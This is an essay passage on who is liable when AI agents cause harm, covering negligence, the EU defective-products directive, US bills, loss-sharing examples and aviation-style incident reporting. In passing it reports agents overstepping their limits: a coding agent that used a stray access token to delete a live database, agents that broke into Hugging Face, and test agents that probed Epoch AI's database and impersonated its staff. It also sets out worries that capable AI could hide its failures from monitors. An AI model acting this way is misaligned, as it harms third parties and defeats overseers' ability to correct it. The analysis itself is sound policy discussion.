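The claimants in the benefits case may not need any of these to recover the missed payments, because they were entitled to the money and could appeal. They need them for the losses that followed, such as late fees, eviction or illness.

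### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, was careless, and so caused her loss. Not knowing about the danger is no excuse if a careful firm would have known. The integrator could not plead that it had never thought about estimates if other firms in its trade routinely test for them.

The carelessness can also lie in an earlier decision, as in Porter's account of delegation. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply two established claims from American law to AI agents. A company that delegates work can be liable for choosing an agent without reasonable checks, or for failing to supervise it. Gabison and Xian think the supervision claim is more likely to apply if an AI agent then picks other agents for parts of the task.

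In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided Moffatt v. Air Canada, a negligence case. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that passengers could buy a ticket first and claim the bereavement discount later. Another page of the airline's website correctly said that they could not. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts. It was also an easy case, since the airline could have checked the chatbot against its own published rule.

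Negligence law gives victims nothing if everyone was careful. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* therefore questions whether negligence is an adequate standard for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, however, warns that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. If so, negligence would sometimes work like strict liability in practice, but companies would have trouble knowing in advance how much care was enough.

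### Employers and agents

An employer has to pay for the wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it chose and supervised them well. If the benefits reviewer had been careless, the claimants could have sued the office instead of her. But if she did nothing wrong, the office isn't liable under this rule.

An AI agent is not an employee and cannot itself commit a legal wrong, but Gabison and Xian suggest that, as agents become more autonomous, courts might do better to treat their work as a service than as a product. A company would then be liable if its agent failed to take reasonable care. To decide that, a court would have to compare the agent with a careful person and settle how much that imagined person knows, which is also the difficulty with Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap. Employers are also not usually liable in this way for independent contractors, and the data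 firm's agent is more like a contractor than an employee.

Some courts and lawmakers have treated what the software does as the company's own act. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the summaries had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the sources they cited made that connection. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check for themselves. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected that defence and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's business. The case was about text, not an agent's actions, but the reasoning extends naturally to a letter that an agent drafts and sends.

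California has written a similar rule into law. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new kind of liability, so a claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for her claim. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, has also refused to treat AI agents as independent actors.

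In Mobley v. Workday, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software helped to reject him for more than a hundred jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. Workday was not the employer, but in July 2024 the judge let the case continue on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of the work of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. If the theory succeeds, a vendor could be liable even when its customer formally makes the decision.

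### The European rules on defective products

Under strict product liability, the claimant does not have to show that anybody was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, extends strict liability to software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The old rules still apply to earlier products.

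A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. According to the directive's preamble, a company that builds a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should still have to pay for any resulting harm, which directly answers Matthias.

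Porter's care-home robot pulled a resident too hard while a lawnmower was running. Even if the robot's makers did not deserve blame, the resident could claim compensation under the directive, because a person is entitled to expect that a lifting robot will not injure him. The makers could not avoid liability by mentioning the danger in the operating manual, since the directive's preamble says that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Matthias, by contrast, thought that a good manual passes responsibility to the operator.

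The makers have one defence that resembles a responsibility gap. They escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under their control. Their own knowledge is irrelevant. The strength of this defence will depend on how courts describe the defect, just as foreseeability depended on how one described the harm. The robot's makers might have been unable to discover the effect of the lawnmower, but they could have discovered that the robot's force had no limit. Member states can remove the defence for particular types of product if they can justify this in the public interest.

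Victims often lack the evidence to prove a defect in software. Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, the defendant has to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, although courts can limit who sees its trade secrets. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, which can include a rule requiring it to keep logs;
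- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use.

If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. If the case is so complex that a claimant would face excessive difficulty proving it even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes her case hard to prove. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

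Disclosure and a presumption change who loses when there is not enough evidence, which is often the most important question in AI cases, but they do not make anyone more responsible for the harm. If nobody can explain a company's system, the company benefits under the ordinary rule but may have to pay under the directive.

Member states must put the directive into national law, and some are late. Austria's government had not presented a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Until parliament passes one, victims there may have to rely on the old rules, because a directive does not normally impose duties on private companies without a national law.

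### Sharing a loss

Suppose an AI product injures someone and causes a loss of 1,000,000. A court attributes 50 percent of the loss to the developer, 30 percent to the integrator and 20 percent to the deployer, but the integrator is bankrupt.

| Party | Share of the loss | Pays if each owes only its share | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 500,000 | 500,000 | 714,286 |
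| Integrator | 300,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployer | 200,000 | 200,000 | 285,714 |
| **Victim receives** | | **700,000** | **1,000,000** |

The last column assumes that the two solvent companies split the missing 300,000 in the ratio of their own shares, 5 to 2, though legal systems differ on this. The victim could also collect the whole million from the deployer, which would then have to recover what it could from the developer.

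If the deployer did not pay the integrator's share, the victim, who had no responsibility at all, would bear that loss. It may still seem unfair that a deployer with a fifth of the responsibility could have to pay for everything, and the rule is harder to defend for a small deployer that could not have known its supplier was close to bankruptcy.

The directive imposes joint and several liability only on the companies it covers, chiefly the makers of the product and its components. An importer can also be liable if the maker is outside the EU. A deployer is not normally covered, so a victim would have to sue it for negligence or on another ground in national law. A deployer is covered if it substantially modifies the product and then puts it into service, which might happen if a benefits office retrained the software for a new purpose. If a victim cannot find out who made a product, the distributor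 becomes liable unless, within a month, it names a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier.

Benavides v. Tesla shows how much these rules can matter. In 2019 a Tesla Model S drove through a junction in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing nearby, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67 percent at fault and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

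Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla did not owe the driver's 67 percent. Under the European directive, a third party's contribution does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. If a European court had found the car defective and valued the losses the same way, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million, but the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

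Insurance helps when a defendant cannot pay. If the bankrupt integrator had carried liability insurance, its insurer could have covered the missing 300,000. Other schemes compensate victims directly, so no one has to identify a liable company. The directive allows member states to use such schemes, preferably funded without public money, when the liable companies are insolvent or when no one is liable.

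AI makes insurance harder because many companies depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 organisations, each with a 1 percent chance per year of causing a loss of 1,000,000. The insurer should expect about ten claims a year. If the failures are independent, a year with more than twenty claims would be very rare. If all 1,000 use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and a billion in a year when the model fails. In late 2025, several insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

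Companies can also agree by contract who finally bears a loss, but under the directive no contract can limit what they owe an injured person. A small software firm, for example, can get a manufacturer to promise not to seek reimbursement from it if the firm's component proves defective. In the benefits case, the suppliers' disclaimers would therefore not defeat a valid product liability claim, but they could still leave the office to bear losses that its suppliers caused.

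### Losses that product liability does not cover

None of this would help most of the benefits claimants. The directive covers death, personal injury, property damage and the loss of data not used professionally. It excludes purely economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy, unless they accompany damage it covers. The executive who missed her meeting because of Matthias's elevator would also get nothing, although the manufacturer would have lost its main excuse. A benefits claimant might have a case if losing her payments had caused a medically certified psychological illness, which counts as personal injury, but she would still have to persuade a court that the software was unsafe and not merely wrong.

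Businesses cannot claim at all. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, ran into a problem with its login credentials while working in a test environment. According to Brinsa, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. PocketOS would have to rely on national law or on its contracts, which often favour the supplier. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by an AI agent.

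In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, partly for claims of this kind. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

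In October 2026, members of the European Parliament still disagreed about whether Europe needed a new liability law. Socialist and Green members called for one, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discussed the gaps left by the directive's withdrawal. Kokalari's answer offers little to victims, because the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and lets regulators fine them, and does not give an injured person a right to compensation. But the withdrawn directive would still have required claimants to show that someone was at fault, so it would not have helped them if everyone in the benefits case had taken reasonable care.

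People can sometimes sue under more specific laws. Mobley is suing under anti-discrimination laws, and the Munich publishers complained of false statements. Whether a victim has a remedy may therefore depend less on how badly the AI system behaved than on whether lawmakers anticipated that kind of loss.

### Proposals in the United States

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. Legal experts doubt that existing law is enough for this approach. For example, it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it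 would have to pay.

The draft CLAIM Act, released by Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue them. This would put the cost on the companies with the most money and the most knowledge of the models. In the benefits case, though, it would target the developer, which had never heard of the office and probably did the least to cause the letters.

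A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care, the basis of a negligence claim, but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Depending on their final wording, these provisions could affect laws like AB 316, but they would be less likely to affect ordinary negligence law, which states did not write for AI.

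Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), client advice from the law firm WilmerHale, expects more congressional oversight of AI companies in the coming year and recommends that they review how they keep documents. Any new liability law would still need the president's signature, or enough votes to override his veto.

### When several companies' agents interact

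Srinivasan argues on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that most of these rules assume one AI system with one identifiable maker. In her example, company X's agent hands a task to company Y's agent, which calls on company Z's agent, and the combination causes harm.

The usual liability doctrines are then hard to apply. Product liability rules for components are designed for products whose parts somebody chose in advance, but here the agents put the product together while it was running. Employer's liability requires someone who authorised the work, and the deployer may not know which agents took part. Joint liability could apply in theory, but the victim would first have to show which companies contributed, and the messages between agents often leave no record. AB 316 prevents all three companies from blaming the AI, but it does not determine which of them should pay.

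The European directive gives a partial answer. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component if it authorised or consented to the component's connection to its product. The component can be a digital service that the product needs to work. If the benefits software had caused an injury, the integrator could have been liable for faults in the data firm's service because it had arranged the link between the two.

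The answer is less clear if an agent finds another company's agent by itself. The preamble says that a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, and the integrator could argue that it did only that. The victim could reply that an agent built to choose its own partners acts with its maker's consent whenever it chooses one. She could also avoid this argument by showing that the integrator's own software was defective, because it is foreseeable that an agent with this freedom will sometimes receive bad information.

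Srinivasan wants the law to require a record of every exchange between agents and a verifiable identity for each agent. She also wants explicit rules for dividing liability. One option she offers is to presume that the maker of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. This seems a sensible starting point because the maker can restrict which agents its own agent may use. The presumption would fit the benefits case, where the integrator's agents dropped the label, but it would fit less well if the coordinating agent had passed on everything correctly and a specialist agent had concealed a fault.

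### Crimes without a guilty mind

Criminal law has fewer substitutes for fault. Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, which usually means the offender intended the harm, knew about it or consciously took the risk. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A person who did this deliberately would have committed a crime, but the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI agent acting on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whom Stanciuc quotes, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them and "no one could be liable under current law".

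*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) argues that this gap extends to physical crimes, because agents can already hire people through online labour platforms. Normally, someone who uses an unwitting helper to commit a crime is guilty as if he had done it himself, and the helper is innocent. Suppose a user tells an agent to recover a debt by lawful means, and the agent hires a courier to collect the debtor's laptop from an office. The courier is innocent because he believes the owner has agreed. The user asked for something legal, and the agent cannot be guilty because the law does not recognise it as having a mind.

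Krook would make users and hired helpers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would create offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. Krook rejects punishing the AI itself as impractical.

Strict liability is harder to justify in criminal law than in a claim for compensation. A company that pays damages without fault loses money, which it can insure against. A criminal record is much worse for a courier who was not at fault, and the person with the least control over the plan would be the easiest to convict, as with the driver in Tempe. The problem is less serious when companies are fined than when individuals are convicted.

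A narrower bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports that an operator would have to know that the agent would recklessly cause damage, while a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so the bill would locate part of the guilty mind in the decision to release the agent, as philosophers do when they trace responsibility to an earlier choice. The bill's prospects are uncertain because Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White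 House, according to *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026).

### Whether compensation is enough

These devices arguably settle only who pays. If a careful manufacturer compensates a resident injured by its robot, the resident still has nobody to fairly blame. Goetze set strict liability aside for this reason, and even a generous payment doesn't resolve Danaher's worry about the desire for retribution. A settlement may also leave victims with fewer answers, because a company that pays early can avoid disclosing its evidence in court.

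The usual reply is that liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators made this argument at a hearing on AI agents in September 2026. The argument does not meet the objection, since it concerns future harms and the resident wants someone to answer for this one. But it does answer Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's concern that people take less care when they can legitimately escape blame, because a company that must pay even when blameless cannot save money by having a good excuse.

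A company's incentive to prevent a loss depends on how much of that loss it expects to bear. Suppose an integrator could spend 50,000 on tests that cut the chance of a 1,000,000 loss from 10 percent to 2 percent. The tests would reduce the expected loss by 80,000, which is more than they cost, so an integrator that had to bear the whole loss would buy them. But if it expects to bear only 30 percent, the tests save it just 24,000, and it has no financial reason to buy them. The problem of many hands can therefore weaken prevention even when every company is liable and solvent. A court could partly correct this by assigning a larger share of the loss to an integrator that skipped the tests.

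The companies could also solve it by contract. Together they would save 80,000 by spending 50,000, so each would gain if they divided the cost fairly. Gabison and Xian similarly say that contracts can allocate these risks well once the law has made clear who is liable. Negotiating such terms is realistic for the integrator and the office, which already have a contract, but the developer cannot negotiate over risks at an office it has never heard of.

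Liability gives companies little reason to prevent harms for which nobody can sue, such as most of the losses in the benefits case. It also has less effect on a start-up with few assets, which can lose only what it owns, however large the judgment. Lawmakers could require such companies to carry insurance, which would encourage care if insurers charged less to companies that tested their products properly.

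## Whether institutions can correct failures without a culprit

Compensation comes after the harm and does not stop the next batch of wrong letters. Someone still has to notice the mistake, stop the system and fix it. In the benefits case, nobody clearly deserves blame, and no company thinks the link between the agents is its job. Many people nevertheless expect institutions to correct AI failures before they compound, as institutions have done with earlier technologies.

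### The normal-technology view

The best-known case for this optimism is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society over decades. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

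Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They expect market forces to provide enough incentive in many cases, and they want safety regulation to fill any gaps. Their main example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and closed, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause these failures, though the sample is small. Regulation mattered more in their older examples. Meatpackers, steamboat operators and mine owners competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost.

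They don't want a person to approve every decision because, like Romanchuk and Bondar, they expect that person to start approving decisions without properly checking them. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security, such as audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and reversible actions. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it crosses a set limit. At the benefits office, a circuit breaker could hold all letters if the number of stopped payments doubled in a week, even if nobody yet knew why the incomes were wrong.

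They also accept that some failures will still happen, so they want society to become better able to limit the damage and recover. Their proposals include early warning systems, compulsory reports of harmful events and legal protection for whistleblowers.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that testing misses some failures. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which would not be known in time to give a useful warning. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, evidently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

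Hospitals could at least check Epic's predictions against which patients developed sepsis, but a benefits office that wrongly stops a payment may never learn of the error unless the claimant appeals.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that correction has worked badly in social media, where they think companies have neglected safety and regulators have been slow to act. They attribute this partly to the fact that people can easily blame a car crash on a faulty product, whereas researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms have done. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. The benefits case is closer to social media, since each wrong letter looks like an ordinary dispute about one person's income. Market forces would not help much either, because the claimants are not the integrator's customers and the office saves money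 on every payment it wrongly stops.

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson challenged the view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed with much of the economic argument but thought AI's dangers could justify extraordinary measures, such as preventing companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They prefer to invest in resilience. After the first internet worms, for example, companies improved their browsers and updates and paid people to report flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers.

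The reply deals mainly with deliberate misuse, where there is a culprit even if nobody can catch him. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that resilience requires passing laws, funding agencies and getting them to cooperate, which the US federal government is not known for being good at. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides of the debate support. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan write that institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their position is therefore better read as a plan than as a prediction that institutions will cope as they are.

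### What correction requires

Each of the four responsibility gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe can interfere with some of the steps needed to correct a failure.

| Step | In the benefits case | Gaps that can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | Someone sees that entitled people are losing payments | Active responsibility, if checking is nobody's job; moral accountability, if claimants get no reasons that they could dispute |
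| Stop it | The office holds the letters and keeps paying | Active responsibility, if nobody has the duty or the power to halt the system |
| Find the cause | Someone discovers that the claims agents dropped the label | Moral and public accountability, if the people who run the system cannot or will not explain it |
| Give someone a reason and the authority to fix it | The integrator changes its agents | Culpability, if nobody fears blame; public accountability, if no forum can demand a repair; active responsibility, if nobody's authority covers the link |
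| Spread the lesson | Other offices with the same product check their letters | Public accountability, if the findings stay secret; active responsibility, if warning others is nobody's job |

A gap in culpability appears only once in the table, because the office can hold back its letters and look for the cause without knowing whom to blame. A gap in active responsibility, by contrast, can prevent almost every step. The table lists only direct effects, though, and a company that doesn't fear blame for failures also has less reason to look for them.

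A court can sometimes act against the thing that caused harm even if nobody can find its owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) compare AI agents to ships. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

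This works for ships because a ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time. An agent may have no money, and its operator can copy it. Scott Shambaugh could not find out whose computer ran the agent that attacked him, so a court might not have known where to send an order. The idea is more promising for agents that run on a commercial cloud service, which could switch them off.

### What delay costs

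Suppose a state agency's system makes 100 wrong decisions a day. It takes the agency 60 days to notice, and then the agency and its suppliers spend another 30 days arguing about whose fault it is before anyone changes anything. By then the system has made 9,000 wrong decisions, 3,000 of them during the argument.

The total number of wrong decisions grows faster if other systems reuse the bad records. A health programme might import the wrong incomes and reject some of the same people, and a third agency might rely on those rejections. If the number of wrong decisions made each day starts at 100 and rises by 2 percent a day, the total after *n* days is 100 × (1.02ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.02.

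| Wrong decisions | First 60 days | Next 30 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a day throughout | 6,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 100 on the first day, then rising 2% a day | about 11,400 | about 13,300 | about 24,700 |

With growth, more damage occurs during the month of argument than during the two months before it. The 2 percent rate is only an illustration, and growth would slow once few people remained whom the systems had not already misjudged. Some bad records would also affect the same person more than once.

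Counting decisions leaves out how long each person goes without money. In the version without growth, if every wrong decision stops one person's payments until the argument ends on day 90, claimants lose a total of 409,500 days of support. If the agency halts the system on day 60 but doesn't restore payments until day 90, they lose 363,000 days, only 11 percent fewer. If it also restores payments on day 60, they lose 183,000 days.

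Most of the benefit therefore comes from restoring payments before anyone has settled who was at fault. The agency may not yet know which decisions were wrong, so it might have to restore every payment the system had stopped, including some it was right to stop. That would cost money, but the agency could recover an overpayment later more easily than a family could recover a lost home.

### Blame or an assigned duty

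The pessimistic argument is that the 30 days of dispute were to be expected because everyone had a good excuse. Parties that nobody can blame have weak reasons to prevent harm, and the previous section showed that liability only partly makes up for this. No one has authority over the whole chain, and each company may hesitate to repair its own part in case the repair looks like an admission of fault. American federal courts generally do not accept a later repair as evidence of negligence, partly to remove this worry, but the repair can still hurt a company's reputation and contracts.

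An institution can arguably stop and repair a system without finding a culprit if it has assigned someone the duty to do so, just as firefighters put out a fire without waiting to learn who started it. If the office's contract lets a named official suspend the product whenever errors exceed a set rate, she can act on the day she sees the figures. The contract could also require the integrator to begin repairs within two days regardless of fault, and leave the question of who pays until later.

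I expect such a duty would work better with a penalty for neglecting it, which would bring back blame in a more useful form.

An official who has been assigned to act on the figures and ignores them has no excuse, because she knew it was her job. Assigning that duty makes a culpability gap less likely in the next failure, although it does not make anyone culpable for the first.

A small case from October 2026 suggests that organisations can learn from a failure without punishing anyone. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, gave several agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of the research group Epoch AI for answers that did not exist, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published accounts, although no regulator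 required it. Trajectory disclosed that its oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers get consent beforehand, monitor agents during tests and report fully afterwards.

The useful lesson, that monitoring should not depend on one person, would have been the same whether or not that manager deserved any blame. But nobody was hurt, and Neely acknowledges that both organisations had reputations to protect. Each also knew that the other could publish. A supplier facing claims from several hundred people who had lost their housing support would risk much more by being open.

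Blame can even slow correction. Suppose the benefits reviewer realises on day 10 that she has approved a wrong letter. If she expects her manager to dismiss her for it, she has a reason to say nothing, and the office may not find out until day 60.

### Aviation's protected reporting

Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

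The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew sends NASA a confidential report of something unsafe.
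2. NASA's analysts read it, contact the reporter if they need more detail, and then remove anything that could identify him or her.
3. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can deal with it. It also publishes reports in a database that anyone can search.
4. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it normally imposes no penalty on a person who reported it to NASA within ten days.

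The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a person loses it if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. The system therefore mostly protects people who made honest mistakes and lets few people escape deserved blame. In return, other crews learn about a danger before it kills someone.

Denmark provides some evidence that this encourages reporting. In 2001 a law introduced confidential reporting for air traffic controllers and gave those who reported protection from punishment. Peter Nørbjerg, of the country's air traffic control company, wrote that the company received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection alone does not explain the increase.

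The NTSB investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator. American law keeps the agency's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which separates finding the cause from deciding who pays.

Aviation still struggles to publish findings and act on them. Agencies around the world have published too few accident reports to produce recommendations that could improve safety, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). The NTSB also cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*. One of the 11 concerned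 whether to require equipment that shows pilots nearby aircraft.

### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Aviation has relatively few airlines and manufacturers, crashes that nobody can overlook, and an independent investigator. AI meets these conditions only in part.

Only a few companies develop the most capable models, but a great many people build and run agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments. Giving operators a reason to report is another difficulty. The FAA can offer pilots protection because they hold licences that it could otherwise suspend. The anonymous operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh had no licence to lose, so a promise of leniency would have given them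 no reason to come forward.

AI failures can also stay hidden from the companies that cause them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, other developers checked their own systems and, Matias and Zhang report, found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A benefits office would have a harder time finding its errors because a wrong letter looks exactly like a correct one. With no event like a crash to prompt an investigation, the office would have to check a random sample of letters against payslips every day.

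AI incidents also lack an independent investigator. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports AI incidents, investigates them independently or learns from them. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation. Fischer and Presta observe in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies currently decide how, when and what to report.

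This may be changing in the United States. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what happened after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which had told developers to report incidents, put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents. A process for large laboratories would probably not cover a benefits office whose supplier had dropped a label.

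Governments could supply the investigator more easily than the other two conditions. A body with power to demand logs from the office, the integrator and the data firm could find the cause without waiting for them to agree on who was at fault. It would not need authority to repair their software, but somebody else would. Otherwise its recommendations might not be carried out, as has happened with some of the NTSB's.

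Governments could also start with a single sector, such as benefits. A state knows which offices pay benefits and which suppliers they use, and it already employs auditors. It could let caseworkers and engineers report errors in confidence to a body outside the benefits department. Independent Australia's *AI near misses* suggests that reports of near misses should show what went wrong, who noticed, who acted and whether the fix worked. The reports could usually give job titles instead of names, which would help protect the people who made mistakes.

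### Whether AI is too fast or too capable to correct

Some critics think better reporting would not be enough. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. A hospital cannot monitor or switch off a tool that it does not know its doctors are using.

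The critics' larger objection concerns AI systems that act against people's intentions. They agree that monitoring and similar controls are valuable while AI remains close to human ability, and that these might work indefinitely if AI never went much further, but they don't expect it to stop there. They compare using ordinary security measures against a far more capable AI to using a good password against a national spy agency. If an AI system could conceal its failures, institutions could not begin to correct them, because neither protected reporting nor an independent investigator would help if nobody knew there was anything to report.

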